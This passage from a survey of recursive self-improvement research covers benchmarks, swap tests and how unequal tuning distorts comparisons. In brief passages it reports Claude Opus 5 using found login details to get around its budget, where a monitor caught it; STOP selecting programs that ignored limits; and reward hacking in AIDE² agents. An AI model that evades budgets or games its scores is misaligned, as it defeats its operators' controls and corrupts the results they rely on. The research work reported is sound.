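The last two versions are the most useful part of the design. If unrelated practice helps as much as related practice, the agent probably learned something general, such as how to move around. If shuffled practice helps as much as ordered practice, the order of the tasks did not matter. Song and colleagues gave each version the same number of game steps and repeated every comparison with five seeds.

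Related experience gave no reliable benefit, even though the related practice had gone better than the unrelated practice, which should have given it an advantage. It did not help in either tool-making test. In the third test, which involved crafting with different kinds of wood, it gave a small gain that depended on a single seed.

These agents were very weak, so their results don't show that earlier experience is useless in Minecraft. In a separate test on 12 longer chains of tasks, the best agent completed 8.4% of the stages on average, compared with 1.5% for an agent that did nothing. Many attempts ended while the agent was still trying to collect wood or craft its first items, so there was no chance to see whether experience would have helped later. The controls are sound, but they are informative only with agents that can do the basic tasks.

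### Environments for running whole loops

Two other projects provide infrastructure for self-improvement experiments, including training services, budgets and scoring. One is *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind RSIBench-Data. It lets agents change much more than RSIBench-Data does. They can revise a model's training data, training settings and harness together, and an experimenter can lock any of these to study the others separately.

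RSIGym reports one number, the average share of the remaining gap that the agent closed on five benchmarks:

RSI-Index = average of (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

Claude Opus 5 had the highest index of six agents, 0.4809, with a budget of $500 for each benchmark. About 40% of that came from AIME, where it raised the target system's score from 31.67% to 97.78%. The agents' harnesses for AIME combined several answers to each question, so some of the gain probably came from giving the model more tries. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 5 closed only 18% of the gap. GPT-6 Sol had the lowest index but the best score on SkillsBench, a set of office, science and finance tasks.

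Meng and colleagues note that each result comes from a single run, that the agents had seen the test tasks during development, and that nobody has yet tested whether the improved systems would do better in a further round. A high RSI-Index therefore supports a claim only about one round of engineering on a separate system.

Enforcing the budget was also difficult. In one run, Opus 5 found login details that let it use other models without the cost counting towards its $500 budget. A monitoring agent detected this, and the team stopped the run and left it out of the results.

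In one small case study, Qwen3.8-27B trained a new version of itself that scored 75.0% on six SkillsBench tasks, up from 58.2%. But the apparent gain came from testing on too few tasks. On all 37 tasks, the new version scored 56.3% and the original 56.7%.

*RSI-Env* contains the clearest test of repeated improvement. It starts with Qwen3.8-27B in a very simple harness and allows ten rounds of three hours each. In each round, the system can retrain its model or rewrite its harness. A separate controller accepts the new version if it is valid and runs, regardless of its score. The accepted version then carries out the next round. The goal can be open-ended, a broad ability such as reasoning, or a named benchmark with scores as feedback.

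The best example of continued improvement came from a run aimed at improving knowledge. Accuracy on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, rose from 82.0% to 85.0% and then to 88.0% as the system updated itself. The system had no benchmark scores to guide it, so it could not have chosen versions by their SimpleQA results. But the system's score on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of GPQA questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%.

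A run of ten rounds may produce fewer than ten improvements. The knowledge run ended with one new version of the harness and one of the model. The run with an open goal produced one accepted change in nearly 29 hours. Another run, aimed at better tool use, went through seven versions of the harness but solved only two more of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks than at the start.

*RSI-Env* also compares these runs with ones in which an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, made all the changes. The outside models did not consistently do better. This comparison can't show whether Qwen became better at improving itself, because it has no run in which the original Qwen system kept making the changes. Answering that question requires a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget.

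### Have other groups adopted them?

PostTrainBench has the clearest evidence of outside use. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several methods that raised scores on it, including DataMaster, AutoTrainess and ANDES. These methods' lead authors did not help build the benchmark. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tests another method on all 28 combinations of model and benchmark, with the same ten-hour limit, and compares it with AutoTrainess and ANDES. It also marks the best score among methods that use the same underlying model, GLM-5.2.

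The research group Epoch AI also tracks the results, but its *PostTrainBench* page takes its scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so it is not an independent check on them.

For the other benchmarks, the evidence of adoption is mostly citations. Xu and colleagues, for example, compare their own benchmark's coverage with that of AI4AI-Bench and RSIBench-Data, but don't run their three methods on either. Most of these benchmarks appeared in the second half of 2026, so other groups have had little time to use them. The benchmark with the most outside use so far tests a single round of an agent's work on a separate model and leaves the agent unchanged.

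### Single steps and repeated rounds

Few tests compare successive generations of a system. Liu and colleagues mark only six of their 51 benchmarks and test protocols as doing this. Researchers devised all six for their own systems, including STOP, Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine. *RSI-Env* mentions the benchmark RSI-Forge, in which an agent works through three sessions and inherits code and notes from the previous session, but the agent's model and harness stay the same.

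An agent in RSIBench-Data may train 15 versions of a model, but the agent that plans them never changes, so these attempts are not repeated self-improvement. In the table, "rounds" therefore lists both what happens within one run and whether a changed system carries on the work.

| Benchmark | What the agent improves | Rounds | Hidden test | Budget per run | Repeats | Itself or a separate target |
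|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues | Training algorithm | One submission | Yes, but some practice data overlaps with it | 4 hours to write code, up to 12 to run it | 1 | Separate model |
| PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues | Small language model | One submission | Partly; the sample run scored its models on test problems | 10 hours on one GPU | 3 for leading agents, 1 for others | Separate model |
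| RSIBench-Data, Meng and colleagues | Training data | 2 to 15 attempts by an unchanged agent | No | $500 and 16 hours | 1 | Separate model, plus one trial on the agent's own model |
| Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues | Harness | One submission | Yes | 12 or 24 hours, with limits on model use | 3 | Separate agent |
| SelfImprove-Bench, Xu and colleagues | Notes, prompts, tools and code | One revision after each new practice task; the changed agent continues | Yes, except at G0 | A set sequence of practice tasks | Main results give one score each, with no spread | Itself, with a fixed model |
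| MC-EvoBench, Song and colleagues | Stored experience | One practice phase, then a test | Yes, a new task in a reset world | Equal numbers of game steps | 5 | Itself |
| RSIGym, Meng and colleagues | Training data, settings and harness | One submission | No | $500 | 1 | Separate system, plus one trial on the agent's own model |
| *RSI-Env* | Model and harness | Up to 10; each accepted version runs the next | Yes, when the system gets no benchmark scores | 30 hours | One result per setting | Itself, or a separate system when an outside model makes the changes |

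## How could an experiment show that a system has become better at improving itself?

The most direct way to show this is a swap test, which compares what an earlier and a later improver produce from the same starting system with the same budget. Few researchers have run one. Most report that the final system scores higher than the starting system, which can happen even if the improver never changes.

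### Five claims and the evidence for them

Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems. Each needs a different experiment.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the starting one | Held-out tests of both, with equal evaluation budgets and a grader that doesn't share the errors of the loop's own scorer | A higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
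| Accumulating gains | The system keeps getting better over the rounds | Held-out tests of the intermediate versions | A test of the final version only |
| Repeatable gains | The loop would work again from the same start | Held-out tests after two or more loop runs, with the spread between them | Several tests of one finished agent |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better systems than an earlier one | A swap test | A better final product, or the fact that the system can edit its improver |
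| Compounding gains | The improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost | A few rounds of rising scores |

A loop with a fixed improver can produce a better product, keep improving it from round to round, and do the same in a new run. Many useful systems work this way, and someone who only wants a better coding agent doesn't need a swap test. Only the claims that the improver has become better and that the gains compound are about getting better at self-improvement.

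A later claim in the table can also be true of a system when an earlier one is false. A loop may reliably end with a better agent even though scores fall in some rounds. A later improver may be better than an earlier one even though the system's scores have stopped rising, for example because they are already close to the maximum.

### Why a single run can't identify a better improver

In a self-improvement loop, the solver and the improver change together. Suppose an agent gains two points in its first round and six in its tenth. The improver may have got better, or the solver may have become easier to improve.

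Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two solvers, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average when it starts from A and 0.8 from B. In the run, the earlier improver happens to work on A and the later one on B.

| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (never observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (never observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

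The two improvers are equally good from either starting solver, even though the later one seems better by 0.7. Comparing only rounds that begin with the same score would not help, since solvers A and B both score zero. Solver B might do everything right except format its answers correctly, while A can barely do the task.

More generally, let g(s, I) be the average held-out gain when improver I works on solver s with a fixed budget. A run that passes through solvers S₀, S₁ and S₂ with improvers I₀, I₁ and I₂ gives information about

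g(S₀, I₀), g(S₁, I₁) and g(S₂, I₂).

But the claim that I₂ is better than I₀ is about

g(s, I₂) − g(s, I₀)

for the same solver s. The run never measures both terms.

More runs of the same kind may not help. Suppose the solver always determines the improver, as in the DGM, where they are the same code. Let φ(s) be the improver that comes with solver s. Now imagine that the improver makes no difference at all, so that the gain depends only on the solver:

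g̃(s, I) = g(s, φ(s)) for every I.

This imaginary case produces the same pattern of results as the real one, however many runs there are, because each solver appears only with its own improver. The data therefore can't rule out that the improver has no effect.

The proof relies on this strict pairing. If two different improvers happen to work on the same solver, the runs contain some of the missing comparisons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that loops come close to strict pairing when the improver changes only through edits the loop itself has made and kept.

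### How a swap test works

A swap test supplies the missing comparison directly:

1. Choose an earlier improver, a later improver and a starting system.
2. Make two identical copies of the starting system.
3. Let each improver work on one copy with the same budget.
4. Test the two resulting systems on held-out tasks.
5. Repeat with new seeds, and report the average difference and its spread.

For a starting system s, the result is

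improver gain at s = average score of the later improver's systems − average score of the earlier improver's systems.

The starting system's score cancels out because it is the same on both sides. In the two-solver example, the improver gain is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from A and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 from B.

A result from one starting system supports a claim about that system only, because a later improver might be better at refining a good agent but worse at repairing a bad one. To support a broader claim, researchers can choose a set of starting systems in advance and average the results across them.

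It isn't always obvious which parts belong to the starting system and which to the improver. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for robots in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. Both copies must start with the same policy (the program that controls the robot's movements) and the same memory. The improver includes the code that updates the policy, its own parameters and its memory of earlier updates.

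Han and colleagues also propose two versions of the test. In one, both improvers receive the same recorded experience, so the test measures how well they use it. In the other, each improver gathers its own experience, so the result also depends on what it tries.

Two starting systems can have equal scores and still differ. Chen and colleagues rejected two comparisons that at first seemed to qualify as swap tests. In the SwarmRSI system, the inherited research records carried parts of solutions into the new tasks. In *Hyperagents*, the experiment moved the evolved solver along with the evolved improver, so nobody can tell which produced the gain.

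A swap test is still possible when the solver and improver are the same program, because one copy can edit another. In the DGM, for example, a late agent could rewrite the first agent's code instead of its own.

Comparing a normal run with one whose improver is frozen tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. The DGM scored 11 points higher than its frozen-improver variant on SWE-bench Verified, which is evidence that it helped, though from only one run of each. But the two runs soon had different solvers to work on, so the result doesn't show that the final improver would beat the original if both started with the same solver.

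Comparing an improver that can change with a frozen one over a whole run may give a different result from comparing its final and original versions on a new solver. Suppose the improver adapts to the solver's changing needs, first by fixing the format of the solver's answers and later by managing the solver's memory. It could beat the frozen improver over the whole run, but its final version might be worse than the original at helping a new solver with formatting problems. Conversely, a better improver may show no advantage over a whole run if both runs reach the highest possible score.

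A swap test also doesn't show where the better improver came from. A human programmer could have written it. For recursion, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore also requires the improved improver to help produce its own next improvement. The survey proposes a two-round experiment to check this.

### Swap tests of STOP and MetaRSI

Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP's improvers on a puzzle in which a program must learn a hidden rule from examples. Each example is a string of ten bits, with a label saying whether an unknown subset of them adds up to an odd or an even number. A few labels are wrong. After each round of self-improvement, Zelikman and colleagues gave the current improver the same simple starting program and measured the improved program's accuracy on 50 new puzzles. Because the starting program stayed the same, lasting differences between rounds reflect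 changes in the improver.

In this test, STOP's improvers got better with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. The original improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), so a low starting score doesn't explain the decline. GPT-3.5 sometimes suggested changes that did little harm to a short program but broke the longer improver. In other cases, the loop selected an improver that returned programs unchanged, so further rounds achieved nothing.

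Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better GPT-4 improvers with the original on five other tasks. The selected improver did better on all five, with gains from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 53.9 points on 3-SAT logic problems. Luck on the original puzzle can't explain these gains, because the tasks were new. But they come from a single improver picked for its good performance, so they don't show how often the loop produces one like it.

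The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could write a better program for improving other programs, but weaker evidence that the new program was better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues note that the first doesn't guarantee the second. Researchers could test self-improvement more directly by having the original and latest improvers each rewrite a copy of the original, then running both results through the same tests.

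STOP also shows why someone outside the loop has to enforce the budget. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits, programs that ignored the limits performed better, so the loop selected for those programs.

In a more recent swap test, the later improver did better. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, built a system that can create training data, edit its harness or retrain its model. The improver includes instructions for choosing which of these to do next and how to divide the budget. After each cycle, which Tan and colleagues call a "term", another agent reads the record of what worked and revises those instructions. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays every role.

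For the swap test, Tan and colleagues took the system from the end of the first term and improved it twice, once with the original improver and once with the revised one. Both runs had the same budget, and the final test tasks stayed sealed until the end. Averaged over five seeds, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

This is fairly direct evidence of a better improver. It covers one revision of the improver, tested on a system from one point in the process. The budget for revising the improver was separate from the budget for using it, so the test shows that the revised improver did more with the same resources, but not that the revision was worth the resources it took.

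Tan and colleagues also ran both versions of the process for five terms. The version with a revised improver gained 26.2 points in total, against 20.7 for the version without one, and the gap widened every term. The widening gap doesn't show compounding, in which each new improver is better than the last by a growing margin, because after the second term the two improvers were working on different systems. Testing for compounding would take further swap tests in later terms.

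The gains per term shrank on both paths, most likely because the system had less left to gain. The swap test in the second term suggests that the system was getting better at improving itself, but someone who saw only the path with the revised improver might conclude that it was getting worse.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran one of the most thorough experiments so far. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that does AI research. It has two loops:

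- In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to raise. It edits the program until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then hands in one solution.
- In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

The grade of a research agent a is its average score over T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

Here x̂ₜ is the solution the research agent submits for task t, and rₜ is its score on private data. While working, the agent receives only a separate public score. The tasks involve training models, solving optimization puzzles and designing harnesses. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade is the highest so far.

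The main run lasted eight days and produced 100 nodes, which were the starting agent and 99 proposed rewrites. The outer loop accepted seven of the rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

These numbers alone are weak evidence, because the same grades determined which rewrites were kept. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, also contains a patch for a faulty scoring script, which crashed on every test case if a single one failed. Some of the rise in the agent's grade may come from this patch.

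The held-out tests are much stronger evidence. Srikanth and colleagues compared the starting agent (AIDE₀), the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. ALE-Bench uses programming contests about optimization, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses real research code. In the WeatherBench 2 task, the agent must improve the core of a weather-forecasting program. Higher scores are better in every column, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

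| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₈₅ is clearly better than the agent it started from, which Srikanth and colleagues had deliberately kept simple. Its advantage over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench, about one standard error on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. On the weather task, the average difference is large, but it comes from three runs per agent on a single problem. Both evolved agents found the same kind of solution in every run, while the starting agent and the human-built one came close to it in one run at most.

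The evidence that gains kept accumulating is weaker. Most of the held-out improvement had happened by step 47. After that, only the ALE-Bench score rose by more than the likely error, and the scores on MLE-Bench and the weather task fell slightly.

The two further runs show that the loop can find more rewrites with higher grades. They don't show that the held-out gains repeat, because the held-out results come from the main run's agents. Chen and colleagues do not count AIDE² among the studies with repeated, independently tested loop runs.

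The evolved agents also did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write faster versions of small GPU programs, then checked whether the speed-up survived when the programs were used in training a real model. The speed-up mostly disappeared, or the program crashed, in 55% of cases for AIDE₀, 32% for AIDE₈₅ and 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the last two figures differ by three cases.

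All these results evaluate the research agent that the outer loop produced. The human-built agent did the rewriting throughout the main run. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the outer loop edited next, but it did not take over the editing. Because the improver stayed fixed, even perfect results from the main run could not show that AIDE² had become better at improving itself.

Srikanth and colleagues examined that question separately in what they call the "ignition test". They put AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both started with AIDE₄₇ as the research agent, and each completed three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-built agent.

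AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40. This might mean that AIDE₄₇ is a faster improver, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the runs varied and each agent had only three. They also used grades from the selection tasks because held-out tests of all six final agents would have cost too much.

The result is harder to interpret because AIDE₄₇'s opponent was the human-built agent rather than an earlier version of itself. The human-built agent was stronger than AIDE₀ on the selection tasks, so AIDE₄₇ could have become a much better improver than AIDE₀ and still only tied with the human-built agent. The test is useful for deciding whether to let the new agent take over the outer loop. A test of whether the rewrites had made the agent a better improver would have to compare how well AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₀ run that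 loop.

There may also have been little left to gain. The main run ended at 0.778, and both sides of the ignition test ended within 0.004 of that. If this kind of agent can't score much above 0.78 on the selection tasks, the final grades would be similar even if one improver was much better. A weaker starting agent would leave more room for a difference to appear.

### How often researchers run these tests

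Chen and colleagues counted how often papers contain the evidence their claims need. They searched preprint titles and abstracts for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 papers, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September. After they removed surveys, position papers and other work without an improving system of its own, 114 studies remained, including 90 of self-described RSI.

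An AI assistant recorded 30 facts about each study from the full text. A person then recorded the same facts for a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 answers, and a third reader, who did not know which answers came from the assistant, agreed with the person on 174 of them. One study in the sample later turned out to be ineligible, leaving 29.

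| Evidence in the paper | 90 studies of self-described RSI | All 114 studies | Human-checked sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% | 58% | 41% |
| A baseline with a matched budget | 37% | 32% | 34% |
| Two or more loop runs with tests beyond the development tasks | 22% | 22% | 14% |

The sample includes 22 of the 90 studies of self-described RSI. Of those 22, 45% tested on unused tasks and 14% repeated the loop runs. The assistant probably credited too many studies with separate tests, so 45% may be closer to the truth than the assistant's 60%. The figures for repeated runs, 14% and 22%, are more consistent, since in a sample this small they could differ by chance. Only six of the 90 studies combined tests of intermediate versions, repeated loop runs and a baseline with a matched budget.

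Claims about the improver are the hardest to check, so another person coded those comparisons without seeing the earlier codes. The two sets agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. Chen and colleagues used the new codes and then applied their strict rule about identical starting systems.

In 26 of the 90 studies, researchers claimed to have produced a better improver. Four of these studies included a swap test with a matched budget, and three included one without stating that the budgets matched. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine made another kind of comparison, such as freezing the evaluator, and three reported no comparison. Of the 23 comparisons, 22 favoured the new process, but most could not show that a later improver was better than an earlier one when both started from the same point.

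The four with matched swap tests are STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS. In Sivia, a learned method for updating skills beat the original method. In MASS, a newer model was better at optimizing workflows, but this result is less secure because the gains appeared in scores given by AI judges, while scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. AIDE² also ran a matched swap test, but it is not among the 26 because Srikanth and colleagues did not claim a better improver.

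The search missed work that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". As a check, Chen and colleagues applied the same questions to 20 well-known studies of self-improvement, 18 of which their search had not found. Eight of the 20 claimed to have produced a better improver, and STOP was the only one with a matched swap test.

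## How does tuning one method more than its rivals distort a comparison?

Uneven tuning can make one of two equally good methods look much better than the other. Researchers usually try several settings and report the best result, which tends to improve as they try more settings. If they try many settings for their own method and few for a rival, some of the difference in scores comes from the extra attempts.

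### The best of n settings

Suppose two methods are equally good. Across all the settings someone might try, the scores of each method average 50 with a standard deviation of 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, that each setting is an independent draw, and that there is no measurement noise. Then

expected best score = 50 + 3 × m(n),

where n is the number of settings tried and m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

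| Settings tried | m(n) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 54.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 57.5 |

If two methods are equally good, a team that tries 50 settings for its own method and one for the rival will, on average, report an advantage of 6.7 points. If the team tries ten settings for the rival, the false advantage shrinks to 2.1 points, but its own method still scores higher five times out of six. With that same tuning, a rival that was truly two points better at every setting would only about tie.

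Most of the benefit of tuning comes from the first few settings tried. Trying ten settings instead of one adds 4.6 points, while trying 100 instead of 50 adds only 0.8. Even modest tuning of a baseline therefore removes much of the distortion.

A held-out test does not solve this problem. In the example, the best setting really does score about 56.7, and it would do so again on new tasks of the same kind. The mistake is to conclude that the method is better, when the rival has equally good settings that nobody looked for. (Noisy scoring is a separate problem, because the highest score is then partly luck.)

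Real tuning is more complicated than this, because default settings are often better than a random choice and good tuning programs use earlier results to decide what to try next. The size of the effect also depends on how sensitive a method is to its settings. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, 50 settings would add only about 2.2 points.

### How tuning becomes unequal

The most obvious way to tune one method more than its rivals is to leave the rivals at their defaults. *LLaMEA* (van Stein and Bäck, 2024) presents a system in which a language model writes an optimization algorithm and revises it based on how well it performs. One of the paper's baselines was EoH, an earlier system of a similar kind, and van Stein and Bäck kept all of EoH's hyperparameters at their default values.

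Van Stein and Bäck tried LLaMEA with three GPT models and two rules for choosing which program to revise, and entered the best of these six combinations in the comparison. They had also tried each model with more detailed feedback, which never helped, so they chose LLaMEA's configuration from nine in total. EoH had only one configuration. It used GPT-4, the model that had worked best for LLaMEA, and almost the same prompt, which they had developed for LLaMEA partly by experiment.

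LLaMEA produced better algorithms than EoH on average over five runs. Some of this advantage probably comes from the method itself, since LLaMEA can react to error messages and write a whole program, while EoH writes a single function and cannot debug it. But the choice of configuration clearly mattered too, since always revising the best program so far helped with GPT-4 and hurt with GPT-4o. Nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain if EoH's configuration had been selected in a similar way.

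The same paper handles another comparison much better. Van Stein and Bäck tested the algorithms that LLaMEA had written against CMA-ES, a standard optimization method, in both a default and a heavily tuned version. On problems with five variables, the scores were:

| Algorithm | How it was chosen | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, default | Recommended settings | 0.703 |
| Best LLaMEA algorithm | Best of 3,657 working programs, from 4,500 attempts | 0.733 |
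| CMA-ES, tuned | Best of more than 52,000 variants of CMA-ES and a second method | 0.742 |

LLaMEA's algorithm beats the default version and loses to the tuned one. Both comparisons are uneven, because the default version was not tuned for these problems and the tuned version came from a much larger search. But with only the default version as a baseline, the results would not have shown that tuning an existing method could achieve as much.

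Another common mistake is to reuse settings that suit a different task or method. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) measured how much this worsens the results of an LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997. A small LSTM tuned on one collection of text and then trained on another had a perplexity of 83.2 (lower is better). Tuning it on the second collection reduced this to 69.1.

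Giving every method identical settings can also distort a comparison, because the best settings can differ between methods. For example, weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small during training, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for the more common AdamW, so a shared value of 0.1 would put Lion at a disadvantage.

The hardest inequality to see is the tuning a new method receives before the reported experiments begin. Its developers may spend months adjusting thresholds and prompts, but the paper lists only the final values. Melis and colleagues call heavier tuning of one's own model "nearly unavoidable during model development".

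### Earlier cases in machine learning

Melis and colleagues found that unequal tuning had probably reversed a ranking. By 2017, newer networks had better published results than the LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Two of them were the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN), which people had designed, and NAS, which came from an automated search through thousands of designs. Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM and these two networks with the same automatic tuner, which in one case needed about 1,500 trials.

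| Network | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All these models have 24 to 28 million parameters. The LSTM moved from last to first, and its lead of 1.4 over NAS is larger than the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues consider a reliable difference. They also changed some details of the models, so tuning doesn't account for the whole improvement. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the RHN had improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more. The NAS result is especially relevant to self-improving systems because an automated search had seemed to find a better design than people had, and part of the evidence was a comparison with an under-tuned baseline.

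*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) found a similar problem in image generation. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Lucic and colleagues compared seven of the many proposed variants, which differed in their training objectives. They gave each the same network architecture and tuned it by random search. Most reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat an early version. The experiments would take almost seven years on a single GPU of the time, which helps explain why few papers included such a comparison.

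### A controlled test of optimizers

The most thorough recent test concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models. Several newer optimizers were claimed to train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast, yet few developers of large models adopted them. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that the AdamW baselines were badly tuned.

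Several papers on new optimizers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A better-tuned AdamW could therefore beat the usual AdamW baseline by as much as the new optimizers claimed to.

Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with the same procedure:

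1. They started near the settings recommended for each optimizer.
2. They varied one setting at a time over a fixed list of values, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) by more than 0.003.
3. They went through the settings again until no single change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of training data.
4. They picked out the settings whose best value changed with scale, and tuned only those for six more expensive combinations.
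5. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best values instead of searching for them.

The prediction in step 5 used a formula fitted to the earlier results,

h(N, D) = αN^(−A) D^(−B) + β,

where h is the best value of a setting, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. As a check, they ran the full search for AdamW on one of the largest models. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

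An optimizer counted as 1.4 times as fast as AdamW if AdamW would need 1.4 times as much data to reach the same loss. After tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, AdamW also did as well as the newer optimizers on a set of ordinary language tasks, averaging 67.2% against 67.0% for Muon, one of the best.

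Tuning explains only part of the drop from 2 to 1.1. Better baselines most likely explain the fall to 1.4, which happened on small models. The further fall to 1.1 came with larger models, so it reflects a real limit of the new optimizers. The optimizer Soap supports this reading, because its inventors had tuned AdamW separately and their claim of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

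Their results also show that a small tuning mistake can change a ranking. On a model with 520 million parameters, doubling the learning rate from its best value eliminated Soap's advantage over another optimizer, Mars.

Even careful tuning did not produce an agreed ranking. Another large comparison from 2025 placed Mars ahead of Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse and attributed most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The other team's best-tuned experiments used much smaller batches, which probably favored Mars. Tuning can make a comparison fair for one set-up, but a different method may win in another.

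### When the method is itself a tuner

A self-improvement loop makes this problem harder to avoid because it works by trying many versions and keeping the best. The starting system is one version that nobody has optimized for the tasks, while the final system may be the best of 100. The final system is therefore almost certain to score higher, even if the loop does nothing an ordinary tuning program couldn't do.

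*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that running the same team of AI agents several times and keeping the best result raises the score without any change to the agents. A gain that seems to come from a better design may therefore come from more search.

The measured gain from AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent, depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Its final agent scored 0.075 more than the starting agent on the tasks that guided the search, but only 0.029 more than the human-built agent. More than half of the improvement over the starting agent was therefore needed just to match an agent that already existed.

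The starting agent was easy to improve. Srikanth and colleagues made this agent by simplifying an older one and removing the parts specific to machine learning. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into many of its prompts, so the prompts kept growing. In some of the later tests, they grew too long for the language model and the run ended early. One of the main changes in the final agent was to replace this history with a short summary.

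An engineer might have fixed much of this by adding a setting that limits how many past attempts go into the prompt. The loop's discovery still has value because the loop found the problem by itself, but this possible fix leaves open how much simple tuning would have improved the same agent.

A comparison with the human-built agent can't settle that question, because the agent's two years of development are hard to convert into a number of trials and it was a different program from the starting agent. A frozen-improver baseline, like the DGM's, is a better match, but it tests something different because a language model still rewrites the agent's code.

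The missing control is to spend the loop's budget on ordinary tuning of the starting system:

1. List the starting system's adjustable settings, such as temperature, the number of attempts per task, time limits and the length of the history in its prompts.
2. Choose a sensible range for each setting before seeing any results.
3. Give an ordinary tuning program the same development tasks and the same total budget as the self-improvement loop.
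4. Test the starting system, the best tuned version and the loop's final system on the same held-out tasks.

The total gain then splits into two parts:

final − start = (tuned start − start) + (final − tuned start).

The first part is what ordinary tuning achieves, and the second is what the self-improvement loop adds. Srikanth and colleagues report no such control for AIDE². One of the loop's rejected rewrites did tune how often the agent explores new ideas, and it scored 0.006 below the best agent at that point. But this was a single change to an agent that the loop had already improved, so it is weak evidence of how well a tuned version of the starting agent would do.

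### How much of the gain can ordinary tuning match?

The best evidence comes from systems in which an unchanging agent improves a separate training program. Researchers have compared some of these systems with ordinary tuning from the same starting point. The systems are not recursive, but like recursive ones, they search by editing code and keeping the changes that raise a score.

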